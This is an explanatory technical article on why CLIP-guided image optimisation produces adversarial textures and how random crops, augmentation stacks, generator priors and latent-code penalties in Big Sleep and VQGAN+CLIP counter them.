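# Adversarial textures in CLIP-guided image synthesis, and the augmentations and priors used against them

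## How an image is optimised against CLIP, and what goes wrong

CLIP-guided image synthesis makes a picture from a written description using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match but cannot itself generate images. A program starts from noise or random brush strokes, computes which small changes would raise the picture's score against the description, makes them, and repeats this a few hundred times. This procedure, usually called direct optimisation, does not train a new model.

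Artists and researchers worked like this mainly in 2021 and 2022. According to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, an early account, OpenAI published CLIP's code and weights on 5 January 2021, and within a day people on Twitter, most notably @advadnoun and @quasimondo, were using it to steer image generators. OpenAI had built CLIP to recognise images, and little about it suggested a use in art.

When nothing restrains the changes to the image, the CLIP score typically climbs while the picture fills with noise or disconnected fragments, and a viewer cannot find what the text describes. These patterns are called adversarial textures, and much of the work on CLIP-guided synthesis went into avoiding them.

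### CLIP and the CLIP score

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length, which is 512 numbers in one widely used version. Both vectors lie in the same space, so a program can compare them directly.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes the training that makes the comparison meaningful. The team collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computed the similarity of every image to every text. Of the resulting N² values, N belong to real pairs and N² − N to mismatches. The training adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the mismatches, so that each image could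 be matched to its own text within the batch, and each text to its own image. This method, called contrastive training, only requires the encoders to distinguish the right partner from the wrong ones, not to predict the words of a caption or reconstruct a picture. The only change the team applied to the images was a random square crop.

The CLIP score of an image and a text measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

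CLIP scores for well-matched images and captions are much lower than a newcomer might expect. *LAION-400M* (2021), a public collection of captioned images, used CLIP to discard badly matched pairs, with a cutoff of 0.3 chosen by inspecting examples by eye. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of such filtering, gives a cutoff of 0.28 for the LAION-2B-en collection. It also reports that DataComp, another collection, keeps the top 30% of pairs, which puts the cutoff at 0.281 with one CLIP model (ViT-B/32) and 0.243 with a larger one (ViT-L/14). Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which CLIP model produced it.

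Even for ordinary photographs that nobody has optimised, the CLIP score is a loose guide to whether a description is true. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of the 0.3 cutoff, reports that several stock test photographs scored under 0.3 with reasonably accurate descriptions, while the official 2012 portrait of Barack Obama scored above 0.3 with a conspiracy theorist's caption.

### One step of direct optimisation

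The program encodes the text once, which gives a fixed target vector v. Each step then runs as follows.

1. The program makes the image from its current parameters. These may be the pixel values themselves, the positions and colours of a set of strokes, or a latent code, meaning the numbers that a generator network turns into a picture.
2. It resizes the image to CLIP's input size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels, and passes it through the image encoder, which gives a vector u.
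3. It compares u with v by means of a loss, a single number that falls as the match improves.
4. It works backwards through the whole calculation to find the gradient: for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. This is possible because every operation, including the drawing of strokes in a suitable renderer, is differentiable.
5. It moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step begins.

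CLIP's weights stay fixed throughout. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) optimises the latent code of an image generator, running for 400 steps in its experiments. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) optimises strokes and compares methods after 250 steps. It generally produces a drawing in under a minute on a typical graphics card.

The simplest loss is the cosine with its sign reversed, and Frans and colleagues use that. Crowson and colleagues use the squared spherical distance instead, which spread through many of the later programs. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmagic.models.editors.disco_diffusion.guider* computes it in three lines: scale both vectors to length 1, then take

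L = 2 · arcsin²(‖u − v‖ / 2),

where ‖u − v‖ is the straight-line distance between the tips of the two vectors. The formula looks odd but is only the angle in disguise. Let θ be the angle between u and v. For vectors of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ = 4 sin²(θ/2),

so ‖u − v‖ / 2 = sin(θ/2). The arcsine of that is θ/2, its square is θ²/4, and doubling gives

L = θ²/2.

A cosine of 0.3 is roughly LAION's threshold for accepting a real image-text pair. At that value, the tips of the two embedding vectors are √1.4 ≈ 1.183 apart. Half that distance is 0.592, and its arcsine is 0.633 radians. Squaring and doubling the arcsine gives a loss of about 0.80. The angle between the vectors is 1.27 radians, or 72.5 degrees, so even the embeddings of a well-matched image and text are closer to perpendicular than to pointing the same way. At a right angle, the loss would be 1.23.

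For a single image, the choice between the two losses matters fairly little. Both fall whenever the angle shrinks, so they rank any set of images in the same order, and a meaningless image with a high cosine gets a low loss under either. They differ in slope, which is θ for θ²/2 and sin θ for the reversed cosine. At 72.5 degrees, those slopes are 1.27 and 0.95.

### What counts as an adversarial texture

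An adversarial texture is a visible pattern, produced by optimisation, that raises an image's CLIP score without looking to people like what the text describes. It may be fine-grained noise or fragments of a motif repeated with no overall arrangement. The definition relies on human judgement because the CLIP score is what the program optimises, so it cannot also be used to check the result. The term also applies to parts of an image. Crowson and colleagues report that a largely coherent image often still contains patches of unwanted texture.

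A related but better-known kind of adversarial example is a photograph with changes too small to see that make a model misclassify it. Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* showed within about a week of CLIP's release that the model was vulnerable to these. Fort used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP classified 87.37% of them correctly by choosing the class name whose vector best matched the photograph's. Fort then altered photographs by following the gradient towards a wrong class name, and typically needed fewer than 100 steps before CLIP gave that class more than 90% probability. In one case, CLIP classified a photograph of an aeroplane as a frog, though it still looked like an aeroplane.

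In *Pixels still beat text* (March 2021), Fort compared this attack with a cruder one, in which a handwritten label is stuck on a photograph. CLIP responds strongly to writing, so the label tends to decide the classification. With the correct label pasted on, CLIP classified all 10,000 test images correctly. Small pixel changes could still make it misclassify the labelled images, and these changes were hard to see without subtracting one image from the other. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), Krakover, Levi and colleagues still found CLIP sensitive to imperceptible changes, and used that sensitivity to detect attacks on other classifiers.

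Fort's examples change CLIP's output without visibly changing the photograph. Direct optimisation from noise has no original photograph to preserve and no limit on how much the pixels can change, so the patterns the gradient favours accumulate until they make up the whole image. The mechanism may well be the same in both cases, but only the visible patterns are a problem for someone who wants a picture.

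A strange texture is not necessarily adversarial. *Alien Dreams* praises the images of early 2021 as weird, trippy and abstract. Crowson and colleagues say they do not aim for photographic realism, and one of their prompts asks for an astronaut in the style of van Gogh. If a viewer can find the astronaut, the swirling sky behind it is a matter of style, not an adversarial texture.

A crude depiction of the prompt is harder to distinguish from an adversarial texture by eye. An orange smear over a dark line is a poor image of "a sunset", and a stranger might not guess the prompt from it. But whatever score it gets comes from features that a sunset has, so further optimisation along the same lines should make the sunset clearer. With an adversarial texture, the score keeps rising but the subject never becomes recognisable. A single image may not be enough to tell which of the two it is, so it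 helps to watch how the image changes during the run, or to check it with a model that wasn't used in the optimisation.

Legible writing is hard to classify. An optimised picture can raise its score by spelling out a word from its prompt, which is a kind of shortcut. Fort argued that a written label should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. Under the definition above, it is not an adversarial texture either, because people can read the word and learn part of what the prompt says.

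### Why the failure is to be expected

CLIP was trained on images from the internet. Even the mismatched pairs in each batch combined a real image with the text of another real image. CLIP was therefore never trained to give optimised noise a low score, and the score it gives such noise is a by-product of weights fitted to real images and their text.

There are also a great many such inputs. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, which the encoder reduces to 512. To a first approximation, any given image can therefore be changed in at least 150,016 independent directions without altering the vector. The score reduces the 512 numbers to one. A vast range of images share any given score, most of them show nothing recognisable, and the score can't be used to separate the few pictures from the rest.

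Counting directions shows that nonsense images could score highly, but not that an optimiser will find them. *CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) provides some evidence that it will. The paper describes single images, unrecognisable to people, that score highly for many widely different prompts at once and can outscore real pictures of the thing named. It connects this with a "modality gap", meaning that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space, which limits how well any real image can score. This fits the low thresholds used by dataset builders. Real pairs cluster around 0.3, so an optimiser that passes that level enters a range where the training supplied hardly any examples of good matches.

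The gradient does carry some meaning, however. Fort found that his altered photographs fooled CLIP under other descriptions too. The aeroplane he had pushed towards "frog" also matched "toad", and one pushed towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", although the effect weakened as the descriptions grew vaguer. Fort took this as a sign that, to CLIP, the altered image resembles the broad concept and not just the one label. If that is right, the gradient mixes content that people could see with content that they cannot, and suppressing the latter might leave a recognisable picture.

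### The same trouble in DeepDream and feature visualisation

Researchers had met this problem years before CLIP, when they ran image classifiers in reverse to see what the networks had learned. In *Inceptionism*, the Google post that introduced the images later known as DeepDream, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and adjusted it towards whatever a classifier would label "banana". This did not work very well until they imposed a condition that holds for natural images, such as that neighbouring pixels should be correlated. The DeepDream notebook that Google Research released also shifts the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels each way, before each step and shifts it back afterwards, so a pattern that works only at one exact position gains little.

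*Feature Visualization* (2017), a survey of ways to picture what the parts of a network respond to, reports that plain optimisation produces noise and "nonsensical high-frequency patterns" that seem closely related to adversarial examples. It suggests that part of the cause is layers that skip across the image at fixed intervals, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but acknowledges that the patterns are not fully understood. The network was GoogLeNet, a convolutional classifier, so the explanation applies easily to the convolutional versions of CLIP and less obviously to the transformer versions. The article also reports that a long enough run tends to reveal, beneath the noise, some of what the network detects, which agrees with Fort's reading of CLIP.

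The article sorts the remedies by how strongly they restrict the image. Smoothness penalties, which penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, remove noise but also blur legitimate edges. Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale take little computation, and even small ones help considerably. A learned prior, such as a generator whose latent code the program optimises in place of pixels, gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generator. That ambiguity is a problem for anyone studying what CLIP itself has learned, though it need not concern an artist.

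People who began using CLIP to make images in 2021 could therefore draw on existing methods for most of their safeguards, which are of four kinds. With random crops, CLIP scores many randomly placed pieces of the picture, so no pattern can depend on one fixed framing. An augmentation stack also flips, tilts or recolours each of these pieces, or adds noise to it, before CLIP scores it. Multi-model averaging combines the scores or gradients of several CLIP models, because a pattern that exploits one model may fail with another. With a generator prior, the optimiser adjusts a latent code or a set of strokes instead of individual pixels, so it cannot produce most meaningless images.

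## Big Sleep: scoring many random crops instead of the whole image

Random crops came into CLIP-guided synthesis with Big Sleep, a notebook (a program that anyone can run from a web browser) that Ryan Murdock released in January 2021. Murdock, who had shared early experiments on Twitter as @advadnoun, was a 23-year-old student of cognitive neuroscience when Digital Trends interviewed him for *The BigSleep A.I. is like Google Image Search*. The notebook joined CLIP to BigGAN, an image generator from Google, and turned a short text into a 512 × 512 pixel picture in about three minutes. ML Berkeley places its release a couple of weeks after CLIP's and says the name alludes to DeepDream and the film noir *The Big Sleep*. On 18 January, lucidrains (2021) opened the repository *big-sleep*, which packages the method as a command-line tool.

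### BigGAN and its two inputs

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network learned to produce images while a second learned to tell those images from real photographs, and each improved in response to the other. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection sorted by hand into about 1,000 categories.

The trained generator takes two inputs, a latent code and a class vector. The latent code is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off. It has 128 numbers in *pytorch pretrained BigGAN*, a public version of the model. The class vector has one entry for each of the 1,000 categories. Normally, the entry for the wanted category is 1 and the rest are 0.

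Big Sleep optimises both inputs, so the class vector can become a mixture of categories that no photograph in ImageNet shows. In *Generative Search Engines* (2021), Colton, Smith and colleagues, including Murdock, were surprised that a network trained on photographs of things like hamburgers and dogs produced fitting images for "The inside of a black hole".

Because of BigGAN's training, a random pair of inputs usually produces a dog or a bird, and many finished images kept some of that look whatever the prompt. Colton and colleagues reduced this by drawing 20 random pairs and starting from the one whose image was closest to the prompt in CLIP's embedding space and furthest from the words "dog" and "bird".

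### How runs failed

A generator works as a prior only for inputs like those it was trained on, and gradient steps can move the inputs well outside that range. Murdock's loss therefore added two penalties to the CLIP score, which are shown in a commented copy of the code in Weights & Biases' *Image Generation Based on Abstract Concepts Using CLIP + BigGAN*. The first penalty keeps the latent code's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1, so that it resembles a sample from a normal distribution. The second pushes every entry of the class vector except the largest towards 0.

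The penalties were not always enough. The lucidrains repository's documentation warns that Big Sleep "often steers off the manifold into noise", and attributes this to BigGAN's dependence on categories. The manifold is the small set of realistic images among all possible images. An option in the tool limits the number of categories it uses, which may make runs more stable but narrows what they can depict.

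AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie* describes such runs from a user's perspective. With the prompt "Spiderman delivering pizza", the image became chaotic, recovered into something like Spider-Man with a single slice, then turned white and stayed white. Strobing colours, blank areas, spots or stripes usually accompanied these collapses, which the post attributes to the search reaching extreme values.

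Most of these collapses were probably not adversarial textures, because an adversarial texture raises the CLIP score. Colton and colleagues observed that the score normally levels off during a run but sometimes drops sharply below zero. The repository also has an option to keep the highest-scoring image of a run, which would be little help if the noise scored best. The optimiser seems instead to have pushed BigGAN to inputs where it no longer produced usable images, and then could not get back. Another failure on the same blog is closer to an adversarial texture. The image for "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" gained ever finer texture but still looked like a dog.

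### The 128 crops

At each step, Big Sleep cuts 128 random squares out of the current picture, resizes each to CLIP's 224 × 224 input and averages their CLIP scores against the prompt. Colton and colleagues report that the crop sizes are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 of the image's side. The code that Weights & Biases reproduces also limits the crop size to between 0.5 and 0.95 of the side.

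Those limits set the size of almost half the crops, because about 31% of draws from that normal distribution exceed 0.95 and about 16% fall below 0.5. In a 512-pixel image, roughly 40 of the 128 crops are 486 pixels wide, about 20 are 256 pixels wide, and the rest are in between. CLIP never receives the whole image, although the largest crops contain 90% of its area. These large crops can shift by at most 25 pixels in each direction, so they resemble the small random shifts of DeepDream more than close-ups.

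Colton and colleagues tried scoring only the entire image, which would have been faster, but they report that it "doesn't work". The generator prior was still in place, and presumably the penalties were too. If this result holds generally, BigGAN alone is not enough to keep the optimiser on recognisable pictures.

The evidence is thin, though. The team bases the remark on what it calls initial experimentation, and gives no images, number of runs or description of the failure. It also found that notebooks of this kind break easily when changed, to the point of producing images with no content. Murdock had tuned the learning rate (the size of each step) and the penalties for 128 crops, so whole-image scoring might have done better with its own settings.

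### How many crops are enough

The same team also looked for a number of crops that would take less compute. They used ten quotations from architects as prompts, generated 25 images per batch, and varied the number of crops (32, 50, 64, 80, 100 or 128) and the learning rate (0.07, 0.09, 0.12 or 0.15). Every run lasted 300 steps. The team then used the recorded scores to work out what would have happened under various early-stopping rules.

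An image counted as a hit when its fitness reached 29. Fitness is 100 times the average cosine similarity over the crops, so a hit has an average CLIP score of at least 0.29, about the level at which dataset builders accept a real image and its caption. The table lists the fastest setup that produced at least 1, 5 or 10 hits in every batch.

| Hits required | Crops | Learning rate | Step limit | Run abandoned if | Hits per batch (lowest / mean / highest) | Time on one GPU |
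|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.12 | 200 | fitness is below 25 after 50 steps | 1 / 4.2 / 10 | 442 s |
| 5 | 80 | 0.09 | 300 | fitness is below 20 after 30 steps | 7 / 9.5 / 10 | 659 s |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 300 | never | 10 / 10 / 10 | 752 s |

Hits rise with the number of crops, but this does not show that more crops make better pictures. From the first row to the last, the learning rate also falls, the step limit rises and the rule for abandoning runs disappears, any of which could have caused the extra hits. The team ran every combination of crop count and learning rate, so it had the data to separate their effects, but it published only these three setups.

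A deeper problem is that a hit is defined by the same CLIP score that the program was optimising, so an adversarial texture with a fitness of 29 would count. An average over 32 crops also fluctuates more from step to step than one over 128. Because the simulated search stopped as soon as the fitness reached 29, a setup with fewer crops was more likely to reach that score by chance.

The team's own judgement offers a partial check on the fitness score. Images of architecture that scored 29 or more almost always matched the prompt and had enough detail, but only around 80% were coherent enough to be useful. In the rest, the buildings were too confusing on close inspection to give a designer any ideas, even though the team had chosen architecture because Big Sleep was reliable there. With the standard setup and prompts for imaginary scenes, such as "A palace with no windows", the team would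 have shown people only about 5% of the images.

The size of the experiment is unclear. Ten prompts, four learning rates and six numbers of crops make 240 batches, but the paper gives "50 × 4 × 6 = 1200". Fifty prompts, or five batches per prompt at each setting, would give that total, but the description of the experiment mentions neither.

### The later crop sampler

Later notebooks replaced Murdock's normal distribution with a sampler that has one adjustable setting, cut_pow. Robin Sloan (2021) kept seeing the same few lines of code in these notebooks and investigated their purpose in *The cutouts*. The code works as follows, line by line.

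1. The program starts an empty list and repeats steps 2 to 5 once for each crop.
2. It draws a random number r, spread evenly between 0 and 1, raises it to the power cut_pow, and uses the result to choose a size between the smallest and largest allowed.
3. It draws a horizontal and a vertical offset at random, from those that keep the crop inside the picture.
4. It copies out the square at that position.
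5. It shrinks the square to CLIP's input size by averaging neighbouring pixels, and adds it to the list.
6. When the list is complete, it joins the crops into one batch for CLIP to encode.

*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023), which uses the same sampler, writes step 2 as a formula. With m for CLIP's input size, M for the side of the image and p for cut_pow, the side of the crop is

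s = m + (M − m) · rᵖ.

The average of rᵖ is 1/(p + 1), so for a 512-pixel image and a 224-pixel input, the average crop is 224 + 288/(p + 1) pixels wide. This is 368 pixels at a cut_pow of 1 and 320 pixels at 2. Higher values produce more close-ups. About 44% of crops are wider than three quarters of the image at a cut_pow of 1, compared with about 25% at 2. The 2023 paper set cut_pow to 0.3, which raises the average to about 445 pixels.

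The resizing method also changed, from nearest-neighbour in Murdock's code to averaging. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Averaging uses every pixel in the crop, and it blurs out patterns finer than the averaged blocks.

Both samplers include the middle of the picture more often than the edges. Any crop wider than half the image contains the centre. A 368-pixel crop of a 512-pixel image has 145 possible offsets in each direction, and only one of the 21,025 combinations includes the top left corner pixel. The prompt therefore affects the centre much more than the edges, which probably encourages a central subject and means the generator mostly determines the corners.

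Most notebooks Sloan found used between 32 and 40 crops, a number set mainly by the graphics card's memory. To test the effect of this number, he made four images with the same prompt, settings and random seed, using 30, 20, 10 and 2 crops. Images made with fewer crops seemed to him fuzzier and more "general", but he would not call any of the three made with 10 or more crops better than the other two.

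This is one prompt and one seed, so it doesn't show how many crops are best. But two crops did produce a picture, whereas Colton and colleagues had failed with the whole image. The program draws new crops at every step, so even two per step give 600 different views over a run of 300 steps. Perhaps the constant change in framing matters most, and extra crops mainly make each step less noisy. However, Colton and colleagues used BigGAN and Sloan does not name his generator, so the two results may not be comparable.

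### Why crops help

Sloan found the practitioners' usual explanation for the random crops in a tweet by the artist Mario Klingemann (@quasimondo). CLIP can only process 224 × 224 pixels, so random crops at different scales let it work on the whole image and the details at the same time.

Shrinking a 512×512 image to 224×224 reduces 262,144 pixels to 50,176, so each pixel of CLIP's input covers about five pixels of the picture. Finer detail has little or no effect on the score of the whole image, so the optimiser gets little or no guidance about it. A 224×224 crop keeps that detail because it doesn't need to be shrunk.

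Resolution explains why crops sharpen detail, but it explains less well why scoring the whole image failed outright. Without guidance on fine detail, the picture should still be a blurry or roughly textured version of the subject. The reason DeepDream's random shifts work may also apply here, extended to scale as well as position. A recognisable lighthouse is still recognisable after a shift of 20 pixels.

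CLIP's scores depend heavily on framing, even for photographs. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) reports a test with ten random crops of each photograph, all between 90% and 100% of its original width. Such crops look nearly identical to a person, but the probability CLIP assigned to the correct class varied across them with a standard deviation of around 0.2, against an average of 0.55. Only about 60% of the photographs kept the same predicted class in all ten crops. An optimiser that scores one fixed framing can exploit this sensitivity to raise its score, and averaging over many framings removes much of that gain.

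Testing crops on an image that is already 224 pixels wide would help distinguish the two explanations. Crops can't reveal extra detail in such an image, so any benefit would have to come from the changing position and scale. Neither Colton's team nor Sloan ran that test. Many later programs also tilted or recoloured the crops, which adds no resolution and so makes sense only if variation itself helps.

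### Why crops can multiply the subject

Scoring crops can lead to repeated subjects, because the program compares every crop with the entire prompt, including crops that show only a corner of the scene. For "a lighthouse on a cliff", a crop of empty sky scores badly, even if empty sky would suit that part of the picture. The optimiser can raise that crop's score by putting another lighthouse in it.

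Smaller crops strengthen this incentive. Suppose a 512-pixel image has one subject, 128 pixels square, at its centre. A 368-pixel crop always contains the whole subject. A 224-pixel crop does so only if both offsets fall between 96 and 192, which happens about 11% of the time. In the other 89%, the subject is cut off, and the score improves if it grows or a copy appears nearby. Big Sleep's crops were always at least half as wide as the image, so they should have caused less repetition than the smaller crops of later notebooks.

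Crops may not be the only cause of repeated objects. CLIP was trained only to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, and a picture of ten lighthouses fits "a lighthouse" better than it fits captions about anything else. CLIP also doesn't reliably penalise a wrong number of objects. When Weights & Biases tried prompts from "one cup" to "three cups" in Big Sleep, it produced cup-like objects whose number had little to do with the prompt. CLIP might therefore fail to penalise copies, or even score them higher, when it scores the whole image too.

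Diffusion models, a different kind of system that makes an image by removing noise step by step, provide the clearest test of the mechanism. To make images larger than those the model was trained on, some programs divide the canvas into overlapping patches and give every patch the same prompt. According to *AccDiffusion v2* (2024), one such program, MultiDiffusion, places several large copies of the subject across the image.

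In *AccDiffusion*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) investigated the cause of repeated objects using DemoFusion, a program that also feeds the layout of a small version of the picture into the large one. When they removed the prompt from the high-resolution stage, the repetition disappeared, but the detail deteriorated. When they kept the prompt and removed the layout information, large copies appeared. They concluded that the shared prompt encourages repetition and the layout limits it. Big Sleep's largest crops may have limited repetition in a similar way, since they contain nearly the whole scene. The analogy is imperfect because a diffusion model generates each patch itself, whereas CLIP only scores crops of a picture generated by another model.

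The remedies change either the crops or the text. *Text-Driven Stylization of Video Objects* (2022) uses CLIP to restyle an object in a video, and samples a new crop whenever a small one contains less than a third of the object. This requires the object's location, which isn't available when a program starts from noise.

Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP-CLOP*, presented a program that assembles collages under CLIP's guidance. It divides the canvas into a 3 × 3 grid of overlapping regions and scores each against its own prompt, such as "sky with sun" or "trees". It also scores a reduced copy of the whole canvas against a tenth prompt. Using the grid raised the resolution from 224 × 224 to 448 × 448 pixels. They wanted more control over composition and did not test for repetition, but with separate prompts, each region no longer has to show everything in the picture. The artist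 does have to decide on the layout before there is a picture. Lin and colleagues automated that decision by generating a small image first, finding which parts of it responded to each word of the prompt, and giving each patch only the words that applied to it.

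## VQGAN+CLIP: a stack of augmentations and a penalty on the latent code

In spring 2021 VQGAN began to replace BigGAN as the usual generator for CLIP-guided images. It builds a picture from a grid of small parts and needs no list of categories. Crowson and colleagues, whose version became public in April 2021, kept Big Sleep's random crops and added two safeguards, a stack of further augmentations and a penalty on the latent code. By the time their paper came out in 2022, more than a dozen commercial apps offered the method, and people had used it through them over 10 million times.

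Accounts differ on who first combined VQGAN with CLIP. Crowson and colleagues credit Katherine Crowson with the idea in their paper's list of contributions. Stochastic Labs, a residency programme, credits Ryan Murdock, the artist behind Big Sleep, in its profile *Ryan Murdock (Advadnoun)*. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it, and declined an invitation to be a co-author. The paper cites two of Murdock's tweets about the work, whose ID numbers date them to early March 2021, some weeks before Crowson's version became public. The paper does not state when Crowson started, so both may well have had the idea independently.

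### A grid of codebook vectors

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, designed VQGAN to compress images. It works in three steps.

1. An encoder network reduces a 256 × 256 image to a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, one for each block of 16 × 16 pixels.
2. The program compares each vector with a codebook, a fixed list of vectors learned in training, and replaces it with the closest entry. The codebook usually has 1,024 entries, and a larger version has 16,384.
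3. A decoder network turns the grid of codebook vectors back into an image.

Training adjusted the encoder, codebook and decoder together so that the output resembled the input. A second network, the discriminator, learned to tell real images from reconstructions. It classified each patch as real or reconstructed, which pushed the decoder to make every patch look real.

Esser and colleagues used a separate transformer to arrange the patches. It learned which codebook vectors tend to occur together and filled in the grid one cell at a time. VQGAN+CLIP omits this transformer. It starts with a random grid and updates it along the gradient of the CLIP score.

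The second step blocks that gradient, because a small change to a vector usually leaves the closest codebook entry the same. The program therefore keeps a free vector for every cell and computes the gradient for the codebook entry that the decoder received. It then applies that gradient to the free vector as if the two were identical. This is called the straight-through estimator. A cell's entry changes once its free vector is closer to another entry.

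### Plausible patches in an arbitrary layout

The codebook rules out most pixel noise. A block of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. Choosing one of the 16,384 codebook entries to represent that block takes 14 bits. Neighbouring cells also affect the decoder's output for a block, so more than 16,384 blocks are possible, but they are still a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns.

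In a 512 × 512 image, the optimiser can put any codebook entry in any of the grid's 1,024 cells, including in combinations that never occur in a photograph. One layer of the decoder connects distant parts of the image, but the decoder was trained only on grids from real images, so it never learned to repair such combinations. A failed run therefore tends to produce bits of fur, windows or foliage with no overall structure, whereas optimising pixels directly would produce noise. BigGAN generates the whole picture from a single latent code, so its failures tended to affect the entire image.

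Esser and colleagues saw a similar problem without CLIP. Good parts did not make a consistent whole unless something controlled the layout. They trained their transformer on faces with a fixed window of 16 × 16 cells and varied the number of pixels per cell. When cells were 8 pixels on a side, the window covered only 128 × 128 pixels, and some faces had a beard on one half only. The faces were coherent when cells were 16 pixels on a side.

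In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection the grid gives. They used CLIP to optimise ImageNet photographs towards prompts such as "a photo of a tiger", then scored the results with SigLIP, a similar model that took no part in the optimisation. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better.

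| What the program optimised | CLIP score, before and after | SigLIP score, before and after | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pixels | 0.12 → 0.59 | −16.2 → −14.4 | 262 |
| A VQGAN grid | 0.24 → 0.44 | −7.0 → 2.4 | 34.3 |
| 32 codebook vectors with no spatial arrangement | 0.24 → 0.39 | −7.0 → 2.5 | 15.1 |

With free pixels, the CLIP score rose far above any ordinary photograph's, while the SigLIP score stayed close to that of a photograph paired with a random prompt. Both scores rose with the VQGAN grid, so much of the improvement was real. The first row started from randomly chosen photographs and the other two from photographs that already suited the prompt somewhat, but the difference in starting points is too small to explain the gap.

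The third row comes from a newer kind of compressor in which each vector can affect the whole image. The VQGAN grid reached a higher CLIP score than this compressor but a slightly lower SigLIP score and a much worse FID. Lao Beyer and colleagues describe the grid's images as spatially incoherent. Some of its extra CLIP score evidently came from changes that raised that score without improving the image by other measures. Their setup averaged over a few large crops but had no augmentation stack, so it shows roughly how VQGAN behaves without the safeguards that Crowson and colleagues added.

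### The augmentation stack

At each step, Crowson and colleagues take random crops of the current image and change every crop further before CLIP scores it. They use five kinds of change:

- horizontal flips, which mirror the view;
- affine changes, which may rotate, shift, stretch or slant it but keep parallel lines parallel;
- perspective changes, which tilt it as if the viewer stood to one side, so that parallel lines converge;
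- colour jitter, which alters brightness, contrast, saturation and hue;
- Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each pixel value.

The program averages the loss over all the views and updates the grid with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate is 0.15 and a run lasts 400 steps.

The team uses the stack because the gradient from a single image is "quite noisy". The useful part of the gradient should be much the same in every view, while the rest varies and partly cancels out in the average. The team acknowledges that a crop might cut out the subject but reports no trouble from this in practice. Experiments with FuseDream, a later system, provide evidence on whether reduced noise is the right explanation.

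Lao Beyer and colleagues used their 32-vector compressor to measure the effect of averaging over crops, without flips, tilts or colour changes. With eight crops per step, each covering 75% of the image, the average SigLIP score rose from 1.81 to 2.55, while the CLIP score, which was being optimised, barely changed, from 0.39 to 0.40. Averaging therefore improved the match with the prompt.

For those, the main evidence is a figure in which Crowson and colleagues compare images made with no augmentation, with one augmentation and with the full stack. They draw three conclusions from it:

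- Affine changes reduce clutter and unwanted duplicates. The prompt was "a child's drawing of a cathedral".
- Perspective changes make the 3D geometry more consistent. The prompt was "the universal library, rendered in the Unreal Engine".
- Noise separates the foreground from the background better. The prompt was a cityscape at night.

The figure gives examples without measurements. Each augmentation is shown on only one prompt, and the prompts all differ, so the figure cannot show whether perspective changes would have helped the cathedral as much as affine changes did. Another random seed might also have given a different impression. Flips and colour jitter have no row. The section is titled "Number of Augmentations", but the figure varies the kinds of augmentation, not the number of views.

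The three effects are at least plausible. A building scored from several tilted viewpoints needs a shape that is still recognisable when tilted. Added noise masks faint patterns, so a faint background texture can add little to the score, and strong outlines raise it more. The effect on duplicates is harder to explain, because a shifted or rotated view of two cathedrals still shows two cathedrals.

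### The penalty on the latent code

To remove the patches of unwanted texture that remained even with augmentations, Crowson and colleagues added a term to the loss:

Loss = L_CLIP + α · (1/N) · ΣZᵢ²

L_CLIP is the average CLIP loss over the views, the Zᵢ are the N numbers in the latent code, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the mean square of the latent code, so it is smallest when every number is 0.

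The slope of the penalty with respect to a single number Zᵢ is 2αZᵢ/N, which means that large numbers get a stronger pull towards 0 than small ones. If gᵢ is the slope of the CLIP loss with respect to the same number, the two forces balance when

Zᵢ = −N · gᵢ / (2α).

A number can therefore stay far from 0 only if the CLIP loss keeps pushing it in the same direction. If the push is weak, or changes direction from one set of crops to the next, the average of gᵢ is close to 0 and the number shrinks. Once all the numbers in a cell are small, the decoder receives the codebook entry nearest to 0. The team says this sets codes with little information to zero, and reports better-structured images.

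The penalty works well on patches where the optimiser added texture that does little to raise the CLIP score. It is less effective against a texture that raises the score steadily, because such a texture produces a persistent gradient, just as a real subject does, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two.

The team weakens the penalty during the run, presumably so that it shapes the layout early without suppressing detail later. The paper describes the term as decaying "by 0.005 over the course of generation", which leaves the schedule unclear. If the penalty lost 0.5% of its current strength at each step, about 13% would remain after 400 steps. If it lost 0.5% of its initial strength at each step, it would reach zero halfway through. The paper does not give α either, so a reader cannot reproduce the setting from the text alone. One public script applies the penalty only if the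 user sets a weight, and divides it by 2i + 1 at step i, which reduces it to 1.5% of its first value by step 100.

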